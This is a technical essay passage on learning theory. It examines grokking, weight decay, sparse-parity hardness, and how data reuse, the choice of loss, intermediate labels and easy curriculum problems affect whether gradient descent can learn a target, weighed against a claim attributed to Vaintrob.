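The critical size also depends on where training starts. An appendix to *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* reports that networks that already had the general circuit kept an accuracy of about 70% with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. The paper therefore calls the critical size "an oversimplified concept". Efficiency alone should give the same accuracy from either starting point for a given number of examples, so the gap is modest evidence that training can favor a solution without reaching it. The critical size also falls as the network gets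 larger, according to *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024).

### Movement along a line of zero loss

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) describes a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has to learn addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit this example exactly. Starting from (−1, 1), training reaches roughly (0, 2) within about ten steps. The training loss is then almost zero, but the model outputs 2 for 3 + 1. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to about (1, 1), where their norm is smallest and the model adds correctly.

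For independent inputs with variance 1, the squared error on new examples is (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)². This error falls from 2 to 0 during the second phase, while the training loss stays nearly constant. Musat proved that in the limit of tiny learning rates and weight decay, a network that has memorised its data behaves the same way. It stays close to the set of zero-loss weights and moves along it in the direction that shrinks the weight norm fastest.

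This example generalises because the smallest weights that fit the training example happen to be the correct ones. If the task were 2x₁ + 0·x₂, with the same training example, weight decay would still move the model from (0, 2) to (1, 1), which is only halfway to the correct weights, (2, 0). In modular addition, weight decay favours a solution that generalises because Fourier circuits are efficient, so they can fit the training data with small weights.

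### Grokking without weight decay

Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues describe as the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspected that gradient descent itself has a similar bias to weight decay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that grokking without weight decay is rare because of rounding. A network that has fitted its training data tends to keep scaling up its logits. When the right answer's logit leads by about 16, 32-bit arithmetic rounds away the probability of each wrong answer. The computed loss becomes exactly zero, and learning stops.

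Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the loss with a function that grows more slowly. Networks then grokked without any weight decay, and the norm of their weights increased substantially. When they instead removed the part of the gradient that only scales the logits, the networks generalised almost without delay. These results support Vaintrob's third condition. With no penalty on the weights, only the training loss can drive the change, so the small loss that remains after memorising must still decrease as the network moves towards the general circuit.

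Other work weakens the link between grokking and weight norm. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports that penalties other than ordinary weight decay can induce grokking while the norm grows. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes the effect to the size of the updates relative to the weights, which weight decay increases by shrinking the weights. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained networks to imitate one that had grokked addition with a different modulus. The new networks generalised without weight decay, even from 20% of the pairs, which was too few for ordinary training. They argue that this refutes accounts based on weight decay, but the imitated outputs contained information that ordinary labels lack, so the result is weak evidence about what drives grokking when networks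 train on ordinary labels.

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) found that in ordinary training, their networks always grokked at about the same weight norm for a given task and strength of weight decay. When they held the norm at a different value throughout training, the networks still grokked, but earlier or later. By their fitted formula, a norm 10% higher roughly doubles the time to grokking. So the norm controls the timing, but networks don't need to reach a particular norm to grok, at least in networks without normalisation layers. On sparse parity, the effect on timing only partly carried over. For training in which the norm isn't held fixed, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives a delay from the time weight decay needs to shrink the weights. It presents this as a complement to circuit efficiency, which explains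 which solution the network ends up with.

Weight decay can also be too strong. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 across different learning rates and strengths of weight decay. Some networks only memorised the training data, some grokked, and some fitted the training data but later forgot it.

### A flat loss above zero

A network can learn a target while its training loss is flat, even if that loss isn't near zero. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 31 with updates of fixed length, so the weights kept moving however small the gradient was. They chose a stretch of 7,500 updates in advance and repeated the experiment with 20 fresh networks. During this stretch, every network classified all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while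 accuracy on the other pairs rose from zero to above 90%.

The share of the hidden units' activity that depended only on the sum of the two inputs rose from about 2% to 12%. A new output layer, fitted to the hidden units using only the training pairs, reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. The hidden units therefore developed useful features before the network's own output layer learned to use them.

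For a one-block transformer, the training loss rose while the network generalised. During this time, a multiplier on the outputs slowly decayed, which made every prediction less confident and can raise the loss whatever the features are doing. Similarly, when the loss looks flat, new features could be lowering it by as much as weight decay raises it.

One can check this by removing a circuit and measuring how much the training loss rises. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this for modular addition in 2023. Removing the Fourier frequencies that the network would eventually use began to hurt its performance on training examples well before the network generalised. The circuit was already helping on those examples, but the memorised answers hid its contribution.

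Grokking therefore refutes the idea that drops in the training loss reveal the pieces. It doesn't refute the third condition itself, but it does expose an ambiguity, because *The subset parity learning problem* requires each piece to reduce "loss" without specifying which loss. The general circuit qualifies whether this means the training loss plus the weight penalty or the population loss. Under the population loss, however, the memorising circuit may not qualify, since it gives confident wrong answers on new pairs. The quantitative reading, which uses the population loss, therefore has trouble with the memorising stage, as the structural reading did.

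### Random labels

Networks can also learn targets with no structure. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that standard image classifiers can fit completely random labels. Each correct answer lowers the training loss by itself, as with a memorised addition table, so every example can count as its own piece.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how much small transformers can store and how fast they store it. Their networks held about 0.785 bits per weight. Half of the table for division modulo 113 has 6,328 entries. Storing a random answer for each entry would take about 6.8 bits, or 43,000 bits in total, so a network would need roughly 55,000 weights.

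The entries are not fully independent pieces, however. Memorising took more passes through the data when the data filled more of the network's capacity. By Song and Ye's fitted formula, filling 10% takes about 37 passes and filling 50% takes about 3,100. If the network could learn each entry without disturbing the others, five times as many entries would not require 85 times as many passes. Entries share weights, so a fuller network presumably has to keep correcting old answers as it learns new ones.

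The same measurements show that which piece is easiest depends on the network. Song and Ye compared the time to memorise random labels with the time to learn modular division. Small networks learned division faster and generalised without a delay, even when they had room to memorise the training set. Larger networks memorised faster, and grokking began at around the size where the two times crossed, though with a systematic offset. Their formulas predicted that for primes above about 168, no network of any size would grok consistently. At 197 and 199, no size they tried grokked in all ten runs.

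Random labels satisfy all three of Vaintrob's conditions if the loss is the training loss, but the conditions then exclude very little. A network could also satisfy them on 200 examples of a 100-bit parity by memorising each label, and still be right on only half of new inputs. For the claim to explain why parity is unlearnable, its third condition must refer to the population loss. Random labels then no longer test the claim, because fitting some of them doesn't help predict the rest. The one exception is a table small enough for the learner to see in full, where the population loss and the training loss are the same and each entry is a valid though uninteresting piece.

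The structural reading again does worst. A table entry is a recognisable part of the table, but if we counted it as a sub-computation, every finite target would be decomposable, including a parity on few enough bits to list all its inputs.

### Changing two parts at once

Gradient descent can also make changes that would fail if each part changed separately. Suppose a network contains two copies of a module, with settings u and v, and works badly whenever the copies disagree. Its loss could be

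L = ((u + v)/2 − 1)² + 1000(u − v)²

When u and v are both 0, the loss is 1. Changing only u to 0.1 raises the loss to about 10.9, while changing both to 0.1 lowers it to 0.81. A process that tries random mutations in one module at a time would reject nearly all of them, since a lone change helps only if it is smaller than about 0.001. But the slope at the starting point is −1 for both u and v, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves both to 0.1 at once.

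A slope describes only infinitesimal changes, and higher-order effects can spoil a real step. If u and v differ by as little as 0.001 at the start, a step size of 0.1 drives them far apart. The difference shrinks only if the step size is below 0.0005, and at half that value it takes about 9,000 steps to cover 90% of the distance to the solution. Redundancy of this kind can make training much slower, but it doesn't protect the modules from change.

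A different higher-order effect is harder to overcome. Gradient descent can change many weights together, but only if the loss already has a nonzero slope with respect to each one. If the loss is (1 − uv)² and u and v both start at 0, changing both to 1 would solve the task, but the slope for each is zero, so gradient descent doesn't move them. If both start at 0.1, each has a small slope because the other is no longer zero, and they grow together. Sparse parity works in the same way, with k weights instead of two.

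This counts against versions of the claim that require each module to be an improvement when added alone. In Musat's example, too, changing w₁ from 0 to 1 while w₂ stays at 2 would ruin the fit, but training changes both weights gradually and keeps the fit throughout. A piece may have to be a direction in weight space that involves many parts of the network.

The contrast with mutation is weaker if one mutation can alter several parts. Leslie Valiant's theory of *evolvability* allows this, because any efficient random procedure may generate the variants. In the theory, an organism's fitness is the correlation between the function it computes and an ideal one. Each generation produces a polynomial number of variants, and selection favours those that measurably improve fitness. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to the ideal in polynomially many generations. Vitaly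 Feldman proved in 2008 that, for a given distribution of inputs, the evolvable classes are exactly those that can be learned efficiently from correlational queries, which return only the correlation between a chosen function and the target. Parities of a fixed number of secret bits are therefore evolvable, but long parities are not. Mutation and selection thus have the same limit as gradient descent on noisy averages, although organisms whose mutations change one part at a time may get stuck well before they reach it.

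## How the verdict changes with the training procedure

The theorems about leaps mostly describe a learner that minimises the squared loss, uses each example once and learns only from noisy averages. Changing any of these conditions can change which pieces the learner detects, and therefore which targets it can learn.

### Using each example twice

While a network's output is still small, an example with input x and label y changes a neuron's weights w by an amount proportional to y·σ′(s)·x, where s = w·x and σ′ is the derivative of the activation function. The label appears only as a multiplier, so the average step depends on the target only through its correlations with functions of the input. For this reason, Abbe and colleagues class noisy gradient descent on the squared loss as a correlational method.

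Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, removed this limit by using each example twice in a row. The network takes a trial step on the example, computes the gradient again on the same example at the new weights, and uses this second gradient for the real update. With d Gaussian inputs, x·x is about d, so a trial step of size c/d changes s by about c·y·σ′(s). Its effect on any other example is smaller by a factor of about √d. The second gradient is proportional to

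y·σ′(s + c·y·σ′(s))·x

The label now also appears inside σ′, so expanding the formula gives terms in y², y³ and higher powers. The network behaves as if it were also training on transformed labels.

For the target y = z³ − 3z, where z is the input's component along a hidden direction, the average of y·z is zero, and one-pass SGD needs about d² steps to find the direction. But the average of y³·z is 324, so a learner that can use the cube of the label finds it in about d steps.

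The same happens later in training. For the target z₁ + z₁·He₃(z₂), where He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, one-pass SGD finds the first direction in about d steps but needs about d² for the second. With repetition, SGD finds both in a number of steps nearly proportional to d. Here y·z₂ averages zero, but y⁴·z₂ averages 3,888.

The *generative exponent*, which Alex Damian and colleagues introduced, measures this kind of difficulty. It is the lowest information exponent that any function of the label can have. Arnaboldi and colleagues proved that for polynomial targets with one hidden direction it is never more than 2, and that it is 1 unless the target is even, meaning that z and −z give the same label. Ignoring constants, their results and simulations give:

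| Target | One pass | Each example twice |
|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | d² | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | d³ | d log d |
| z₁ + z₁·He₃(z₂) | d, then d² | d for both |
| z₁z₂z₃ | d² | d log d |
| sign of z₁z₂z₃ | d² | not near-linear |

The last two rows differ because the size of a product contains information that its sign does not. Squaring the label z₁z₂z₃ gives z₁²z₂²z₃², which tends to be large when z₁ is far from zero, so it correlates with z₁² − 1. If the label y is always +1 or −1, its square is always 1. Any function of such a label has the form a + b·y, so transforming it reveals nothing new. The same is true of sparse parities of bits.

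The sign of z₁z₂z₃ is easier to learn if the target also contains a simpler term. One-pass SGD has no easy first step on the target z₁⁴ − 6z₁² + 3 + sign(z₁z₂z₃), but in simulations with repetition, Arnaboldi and colleagues' network found z₁ in about d log d steps and the other two directions in about as many more. Such targets are *grand staircase* functions, which means that a learner that can use transformed labels can find the hidden directions a few at a time. The network still learns in stages, but it can use more kinds of pieces.

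The theorems cover only the initial discovery of hidden directions, with the output weights fixed and two consecutive steps on each example. Arnaboldi and colleagues did not prove that the same effect occurs when a network returns to an example in a later pass through the data, but they expect it to, because steps on other examples should hardly disturb what the network stored on the first visit.

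### The same procedure with a different step size

Reusing data does not help if the steps are too small. Gradient descent on a fixed training set uses every example at every step, but the best known guarantees for its small-step limit still depend on the information exponent, according to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025). Tsiolis et al. attribute this to the size of the trial step, which multiplies the terms in y² and higher powers. If the trial step is too small, the ordinary correlational term dominates.

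They also found a way to obtain y² without taking two steps on the same weights. For each example, the network first updates its output weight with step size η, then uses the new value to update the hidden weights. The new output weight contains a term proportional to y, which the second update multiplies by y. For the target z³ − 3z with d inputs, training takes about d² or d/η² steps, whichever is smaller. With 100 inputs, this gives about 10,000 steps for any η up to 0.1, about 1,100 for η = 0.3 and about 100 for η = 1. A simulation with 50 inputs showed the same two regimes.

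Two training runs with the same network, target and loss can therefore differ a hundredfold in how long they take to find the first piece. The target alone doesn't determine whether training can find that piece in a given number of steps.

### Which loss?

With the squared loss, the gradient on an example is proportional to the difference between the output and the label, whereas with the absolute loss it depends only on which of the two is larger. When the network outputs 3, the gradient of the absolute loss therefore indicates whether the label is above 3, and when it outputs 0, whether the label is positive. Comparisons at different outputs can together reveal any function of the label.

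Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, analysed what a learner can find out from gradients of a given loss. One of their examples has four secret bits x₁ to x₄, each +1 or −1, and the target

x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄

A learner needs on the order of d³ queries with the squared loss, because no single bit or pair of bits correlates with the label, but only about d queries with the absolute loss. The label is 4 only when all four bits are +1, so a comparison that separates the label 4 from the other labels reveals each secret bit individually.

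The same change can reduce one loss and increase another. If a network always outputs 1, changing its output to 1 − x₁/2 lowers the average absolute error from 1.875 to 1.8125 but raises the average squared error from 5 to 5.25. Whether x₁ satisfies Vaintrob's third condition therefore depends on the loss.

The example also shows that single bits can create a useful slope at some outputs without lowering the best loss the network could reach. A network that always outputs 0 has an average absolute error of 1.5, and no predictor that ignores one or more of the four bits can do better. With the squared loss, by contrast, knowing any three of the bits can lower the average squared error from 4 to 3.

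The absolute loss can also make the order of learning unimportant. A learner with the squared loss needs about d queries to learn the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ if it can base each query on earlier answers, and about d⁴ if it has to choose them all in advance. Joshi and colleagues proved that with the absolute loss, about d queries are enough in both cases. Every relevant bit is detectable from the start, so the learner no longer needs the shorter terms to find the longer ones.

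Some losses provide less information than the squared loss about certain targets. For labels with only two values, such as parities, Joshi and colleagues showed that unrestricted statistical queries are no more powerful than correlations. Their query model also lets a learner request gradients that an actual training run might never compute. But they proved that the same targets need only about d steps in one-pass SGD on a wide two-layer network as in the query model.

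### Parity from a random walk

Examples that arrive in a meaningful order can make even a hard target like parity much easier to learn. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026) considered a random walk in which each example is either the same as the previous one or differs in one randomly chosen bit. If the label changes, the flipped bit must be one of the secret bits that determine the label. With 100 bits, ten of them secret, and a flip at half of the steps, it takes about 590 steps on average for every secret bit to flip at least once.

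They proved that a two-layer ReLU network can also use this information if it trains with a *temporal-difference loss*, which compares changes in the output with changes in the label between consecutive examples. All the input weights start at zero. In the first step, the slope on each weight is proportional to the product of the label's change and the change in that weight's bit, averaged over the batch. For an irrelevant bit, this product is always zero. For a secret bit, it is +4 or −4 whenever the bit flips, with both signs equally likely. These values rarely cancel exactly in a finite batch, so the secret bits get nonzero weights, which a large step size makes big enough to be useful. Training the second layer on the ordinary squared loss then fits the target.

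For any fixed number of secret bits, the number of examples grows roughly in proportion to d, although the constants are very large. The result also covers other functions of a few bits, if flipping each relevant bit changes the label often enough.

This result is harder to reconcile with Vaintrob's claim than ordinary sparse parity is. No predictor that ignores a secret bit can lower the temporal-difference loss averaged over all possible steps, and even the average slope is zero at the start. The network finds the secret bits through sampling noise, which here affects only the relevant weights. A small enough step in the same direction would lower the loss on that batch, but only by chance, and the step in the proof is far too large to do so. Vaintrob's claim fits this result only if an accidental slope on one batch counts as progress.

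Cornacchia and colleagues also proved that noisy gradient descent with large batches gains little from the random walk if it uses a standard loss that scores each example separately, such as the squared loss. The proof doesn't cover small batches, and their experiments suggest that small-batch SGD can sometimes benefit even with the squared loss.

### Very wide networks with added noise

The *mean-field Langevin algorithm* needs fewer examples but far more computation. It trains a very wide network by gradient descent, adding random noise to each neuron's updates and using weight decay to keep the weights from growing too large. With infinitely many neurons, a standard loss has no bad local minima as a function of the distribution of neurons, and the noise lets individual neurons cross regions where the gradient is nearly zero.

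*Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu, 2025) reports that Taiji Suzuki and colleagues used this method in 2023 to learn sparse parities from a number of examples that grows linearly with d, however many secret bits there are. But the computation time is exponential in d, which for large d is far longer than it would take to test every small subset of the bits.

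Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues extended the result to nearly any smooth function of a few hidden directions. In their analysis, the exponential time arises because fitting the target accurately requires weaker noise as the dimension grows, and their bound on the time neurons need to settle grows exponentially as the noise weakens.

The time bound depends on a quantity called the effective dimension. Here it describes the inputs, whereas in Vaintrob's argument it describes the constraints on a solution. It equals the total variance of the inputs divided by the average variance along the relevant directions. If all 1,000 inputs have variance 1, it is 1,000. If two relevant inputs have variance 1 and the other 998 have variance 0.001, it is about 3, and the computation takes far less time, even if the target is the same.

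Like the Bayesian learner, these networks need few examples but may have to search for an exponentially long time. They don't refute the claim, because a piece that takes exponentially many steps to reach is not findable. But they show that a target can be learnable when judged by the number of examples and unlearnable when judged by the number of steps.

### A network built to run any learning algorithm

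The most general counterexample is a theorem by Abbe and Sandon, in *On the universality of deep learning*. If some polynomial-time algorithm can learn a class of targets from examples, then SGD can learn the same class, with almost the same accuracy, on a polynomial-size network they construct. The designer doesn't need to know which target in the class the network will learn. Training uses one example per step.

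Some of the network's weights serve as memory. At each step, fixed circuits use the memory and the new example to compute what the algorithm would store next. Abbe and Sandon arranged the connections so that the gradient changes the right memory weights and leaves the circuits unchanged. For parity, such a network can store the examples as equations and solve them by Gaussian elimination.

Learning parity this way takes much more memory than computing it. For 100 bits, storing 100 equations of 100 coefficients takes 10,000 bits of memory. Abbe and Sandon cite a result by Ran Raz which implies that a network with limited-precision weights and far fewer than n²/log n connections can't learn n-bit parities from polynomially many examples, even though a much smaller network can represent them.

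Gaussian elimination also makes almost no visible progress until the end. With 95 of the 100 independent equations it needs, it can determine the label of only one input in 32 and must guess the rest. This is the kind of case that would refute the quantitative reading of Vaintrob's claim, because training takes polynomial time but the loss hardly falls until the solution is nearly complete.

The construction tolerates small arithmetic errors. With 100 input bits and 1,000 training examples, each weight can be off by up to 10⁻⁷ at every step. The combination of noise and large batches breaks it. The gradient from a single example contains enough information to copy that example into memory, but in the average over a batch of b examples, each one contributes only 1/b of the total, and noise can hide it. As the batch grows, the average also approaches the population gradient, which contains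 almost no information about a long parity.

Large batches alone do not prevent SGD from recovering individual examples. An average of b yes-or-no answers is always a multiple of 1/b, so a learner with precise enough arithmetic can recover the exact number of yes answers. Abbe and colleagues used such counts to reconstruct a complete example. The precision that SGD needs therefore depends on the batch size.

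### Ordinary starting weights

Networks in practice don't start with a computer built into their weights. *On the non-universality of deep learning*, by Abbe and Boix-Adserà, studies what fully connected networks can learn when their first-layer weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, symmetric around zero, so that the starting distribution is the same for every input. Such a network learns a target as well as it learns any version of that target with the inputs reordered or some of their signs flipped. So even one fixed target is as hard for it as the entire family of reordered and flipped versions.

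Gradient descent with noisy averages on random bits has an exact criterion for learning the first piece. A network trained this way can do measurably better than always outputting zero if and only if the target has a correlation of at least one over some polynomial with a product of bits, where the product includes either a bounded number of the bits or all but a bounded number. Two layers are enough, so more depth doesn't make any more targets learnable in this weak sense.

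Products of nearly all the bits are an exception because reordering the bits gives few different products. There is only one product of all d bits, and flipping the bits' signs can at most reverse its sign, so symmetry doesn't make this parity hard. A network whose nonzero starting weights are all +1 or −1 can make progress on it, whereas networks with Gaussian starting weights fail in experiments. Both kinds of weights are symmetric, so symmetry alone doesn't determine the outcome.

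Abbe and Boix-Adserà also proved a result for SGD on single examples, where arguments about averages don't apply. Their target is the sum of the inputs, each +1 or −1, modulo 8, with Gaussian noise added to the labels. A network with symmetric starting weights that learned this sum would also have to learn it with an unknown set of signs flipped. Let |b| be the number of inputs equal to −1, |t| the number of flipped positions, and m the number of flipped positions where the input is −1. The flipped sum is then

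d − 2|b| − 2|t| + 4m

Modulo 8, the last term is 4 if m is odd and 0 if m is even, so it gives the parity of the input over the secret set of flipped positions. The learner knows d and |b|, and the proof fixes |t| at half the inputs, so learning the flipped sum would mean learning a secret parity from noisy labels. Researchers widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this. If they are right, SGD on ordinary fully connected networks can't learn the sum accurately in polynomial time, even with one example per step.

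This argument fails without label noise because Gaussian elimination can find the parity. The results also assume inputs whose distribution stays the same under reordering and sign flips, which is not true of images or text.

### Does an engineered starting point count?

Vaintrob's claim allows any starting weights, so Abbe and Sandon's network refutes it at that level of generality. A defender could call the network a trick, because its starting weights already contain the learning algorithm and SGD merely runs it. But those weights contain only a method for finding the secret subset, so the network still has to learn the target from examples.

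A defender who wants to restrict the claim needs a definition of "engineered" that doesn't simply mean "able to learn parity". Symmetry provides one, because weights drawn independently from a symmetric distribution can't contain a prepared algorithm that assigns different tasks to different inputs. By this test, Abbe and Sandon's network is engineered and a standard fully connected one is not. Many networks fall between the two. Convolutional networks have fewer symmetries because they treat neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones, and a network already trained on other data may have hardly any. Nobody designed the trained network's weights for the new task, but they may contain general methods that help with it, and the symmetry theorems don't rule this out.

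The defence also does not apply to the results on repeated examples, other losses and random walks, because those networks start from random or zero weights and contain no prepared algorithm. The training procedure instead changes how the learner uses the data or which data it gets.

A narrower claim still holds for fully connected networks that start from symmetric random weights and learn from noisy averages over independent examples. To learn a target that depends on a few inputs, such a network has to find those inputs in groups, and each group must detectably affect the network's updates, given the groups already found. Finding a group need not measurably lower the loss. In one-pass training on the squared loss, a group has a detectable effect if it correlates with the label. For other losses, correlation with some function of the label may be enough.

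Joshi and colleagues prove a limit on this flexibility. They define a version of the leap that counts every group detectable through any function of the label, and show that for independent inputs and a fixed error tolerance, every statistical-query learner needs at least about d^leap queries, whatever its loss. For labels with only two values, this leap equals the squared-loss leap, so a parity of k bits still requires about d^k queries.

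## Adding intermediate targets, and whether natural tasks already contain them

The limits on learning parity apply to a learner that sees only the final label. If the data also contain labels for intermediate steps, gradient descent can learn the same target quickly. Vaintrob's claim predicts this, because learning each step then reduces the loss by itself. It is harder to tell whether ordinary data contain such steps.

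### A label for every step

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied a task where the label is the parity of the number of downward-sloping lines in k images. One network scores each 28 × 28 pixel image, and a second combines the k scores. Trained only on the final label, the two networks learned the task for k = 1 and k = 2, but made no progress for k = 3 in 20,000 steps. When the first network also received a label for each line, 2,500 steps were enough at every k tested.

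A network can easily learn the parity of three bits that it sees directly. The task is harder here because the network must learn to read the bits from pixels at the same time. Suppose that early in training the first network classifies 55% of lines correctly, a correlation of 0.1 with the truth. The product of its k classifications then has a correlation of 0.1ᵏ with the final label. Detecting a correlation c takes about 1/c² examples, so the learner needs about 100 examples for one image, 10,000 for two and a million for three. If each line has its own label, the correlation stays at 0.1 for any k.

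Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also measured the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio at the start of training and found that it was extremely small from k = 3 onwards. They therefore attribute the failure to an uninformative gradient, whereas Gülçehre and Bengio had attributed a similar one to local minima.

Kim and Suzuki (2024) prove a result of this kind for subset parity in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. They arrange the secret bits at the bottom of a binary tree in which every higher node is the parity of the two nodes below it. For eight secret bits, the tree contains four pair parities, two four-bit parities and the final answer. A one-layer transformer computes these values one after another. This is a simple form of *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

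The transformer computes each value by taking a weighted average of the earlier values and applying a fixed function. Bits are ±1, so two equal bits average to +1 or −1 and two different bits average to 0. The function maps ±1 to 1 and maps 0 to −1, which gives the parity of the pair. The transformer therefore only has to learn which two earlier values to use at each step.

In the easiest version, the network trains with *teacher forcing*, so it receives the correct earlier values as input instead of its own attempts. Kim and Suzuki proved that for large d, the network can then learn any such parity from slightly more than d² examples in a single gradient step. At the start, the network weighs all earlier values equally. The gradient for each weight contains averages, over the examples, of the current node's correct value multiplied by two earlier values. The right pair stands out because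 its product is 1 on every example, while the average for unrelated values is about one over the square root of the number of examples, or 0.003 for 100,000 examples.

With 32 secret bits out of 64, there are about 1.8×10¹⁸ possible subsets. The intermediate labels replace the search for the whole subset with 31 separate searches for a pair. Even the last of these covers only 4,371 pairs, drawn from 94 earlier values.

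Kim and Suzuki proved a lower bound for training on the final label alone, which depends on the number of examples. If the number of secret bits grows in proportion to d and there are exponentially many examples, no polynomial number of gradient steps is enough. With d^(11+ε) examples and the same gradient precision as in the positive result, the learner needs more than about d^(ε/4) steps to make substantial progress. The theorem requires so many examples because parities are uncorrelated only over all possible inputs. On a sample of n examples, two random parities typically have a correlation of about 1/√n, which could reveal information about the target.

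This is a modest guarantee. To rule out success within about d steps, ε has to be 4, which for 64 bits means about 10²⁷ examples. The theorem also lets an adversary choose the small errors in the gradient. So it doesn't cover the experiments, which used 100,000 examples, but their results point the same way. For 32 secret bits out of 64, Kim and Suzuki compared four ways of training:

- With only the final label, the loss got stuck at 0.5 almost immediately, and extra layers didn't help.
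- With intermediate labels and teacher forcing, the network learned the parity.
- With intermediate labels but the network's own earlier values as input, many steps improved, but the final answer never did, and training became unstable.
- With intermediate labels, its own earlier values and a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones worked, the network learned the parity one level at a time.

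The third result shows that labelling the pieces isn't always enough. A model can't learn a step that combines two earlier values while those values are wrong, and errors accumulate along the chain. For the filtered version, Kim and Suzuki proved that log₂ k training steps are enough, one for each level of the tree, so 32 bits need five. The proof also rounds the weights to whole numbers after each training step. Training in this version still compares every intermediate value with its correct label.

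Even in the successful runs, the loss on the final answer stays at 0.5 until every lower level works. The pieces reduce the total loss only because the researchers added a term for each of them. This fits Vaintrob's claim, but it also means that whether a target is learnable under the claim depends on what else the network has to predict.

### Every sub-parity as an extra output

In Kim and Suzuki's model, the architecture already contains the operation each step needs. Vaintrob described a less specialised test, called parity "with advice", in the comments on *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*. In this test, the network outputs every parity in such a tree at once, without receiving any of them as input.

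According to Vaintrob, methods with fixed features provably still need an exponential amount of time or data, whereas ordinary training "just works". Fixed features can't benefit from the intermediate targets because learning one output doesn't change the features available for the others. A deep network can compute the pair parities in an early layer and use them in the next.

By August 2026, Vaintrob had reported preliminary observations by a collaborator, Sergey, on parities of up to 16 bits. With 16 bits, the network first learned the four-bit and eight-bit parities in early layers and then combined them. With eight bits, some of the feature for the full parity already appeared in the first layer, possibly because there are only 256 possible inputs, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, so the network may be able to learn a direct solution. If the pattern holds for larger inputs, it would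 be a clear case of the structural reading, in which the pieces are recognisable parts of the target. But the extra outputs train the network to compute those parts, so the test can't show that it would learn them without the extra outputs.

### Easy cases instead of labelled steps

Many problems come with a final answer but no worked steps. Reinforcement learning can still train a model on them by letting it write its own steps and rewarding it when the answer is right. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that in one such task, success depends on whether the data include enough easy problems.

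In their task, the model receives two separate chains of n points each, given as an unordered list of links, and a starting point on one of the chains. It writes one point at a time until it writes the end of either chain, and receives a reward only if that end is on the starting point's chain. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every version of this task in a single step, but following the links one by one solves it easily.

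An untrained model sometimes jumps to an unrelated point. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward gives no information about its other steps. If it jumps at one step in five, it completes three steps without a jump about half the time, but 50 steps only about once in 70,000 attempts. When every problem starts far from the end, the average reward stays near one half even if individual steps improve slightly, which is the same obstacle as in learning a long parity.

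Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that if a fixed share of the training problems start within a constant distance of the end, the model learns to follow the links in a time that grows as n², and then also solves problems longer than those it trained on. They also proved that if every problem requires at least some fixed fraction of n steps, the model's behaviour hardly changes for a time exponential in n. In both cases they assume that the model starts with a slight bias towards forward steps over backward ones, as it might after earlier training on text. They analyse a one-layer linear transformer with exact average gradients, and the first result excludes problems of intermediate difficulty. In their experiments, training also worked when such problems were included.

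They ran a more realistic version with systems of equations, in which the model has to find the value of one variable. One model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model. The other had learned from worked solutions to easier problems of the same type. The table shows accuracy on problems at the hardest level, which was 15 for the first model and 20 for the second:

| Problems in reinforcement learning | General-purpose model, level 15 | Specialised model, level 20 |
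|---|---|---|
| Hardest level only | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| All levels up to the hardest | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Easier levels only | 91.6% (up to 10) | 78.7% (up to 17) |

Training only on easier problems gave much better results on the hardest problems than training on those directly. Training only on very simple problems also failed, so the steps between levels matter too. In a separate experiment, Ran-Milo and colleagues fixed the number of difficulty levels and the share of hardest problems, and easy problems still helped substantially, so variety alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

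The easy cases help because short and long problems use the same step, so a model that learns to follow a link on a short chain already has the piece it needs for a long one. A long parity has no such easy cases if every example uses the same secret subset. A ten-bit parity on other positions might teach a network how to compute parities, but not which 50 of 100 positions matter in the new problem.

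### Do abundant labels form a hierarchy?

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) argues that natural data may already contain the intermediate targets, because people label things at many levels of detail. For example, a picture of a car can also have labels for wheels, windows, dark areas and curves. Daniely suggests that people who put text and images on the internet unintentionally supplied a vast number of labels, ranging from very simple to very complex.

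In Daniely's formal version, each example has n yes-or-no labels, arranged in levels that the learner doesn't know. Every first-level label is a simple function of the input, and every higher label is a simple function of labels on the level below. A *simple function* here is the sign of a polynomial of bounded degree, which includes any yes-or-no function of a fixed number of labels. Daniely proves that a residual network, whose layers each add a correction to the previous layer's output, learns all the labels from polynomially many examples when SGD trains the layers one after another.

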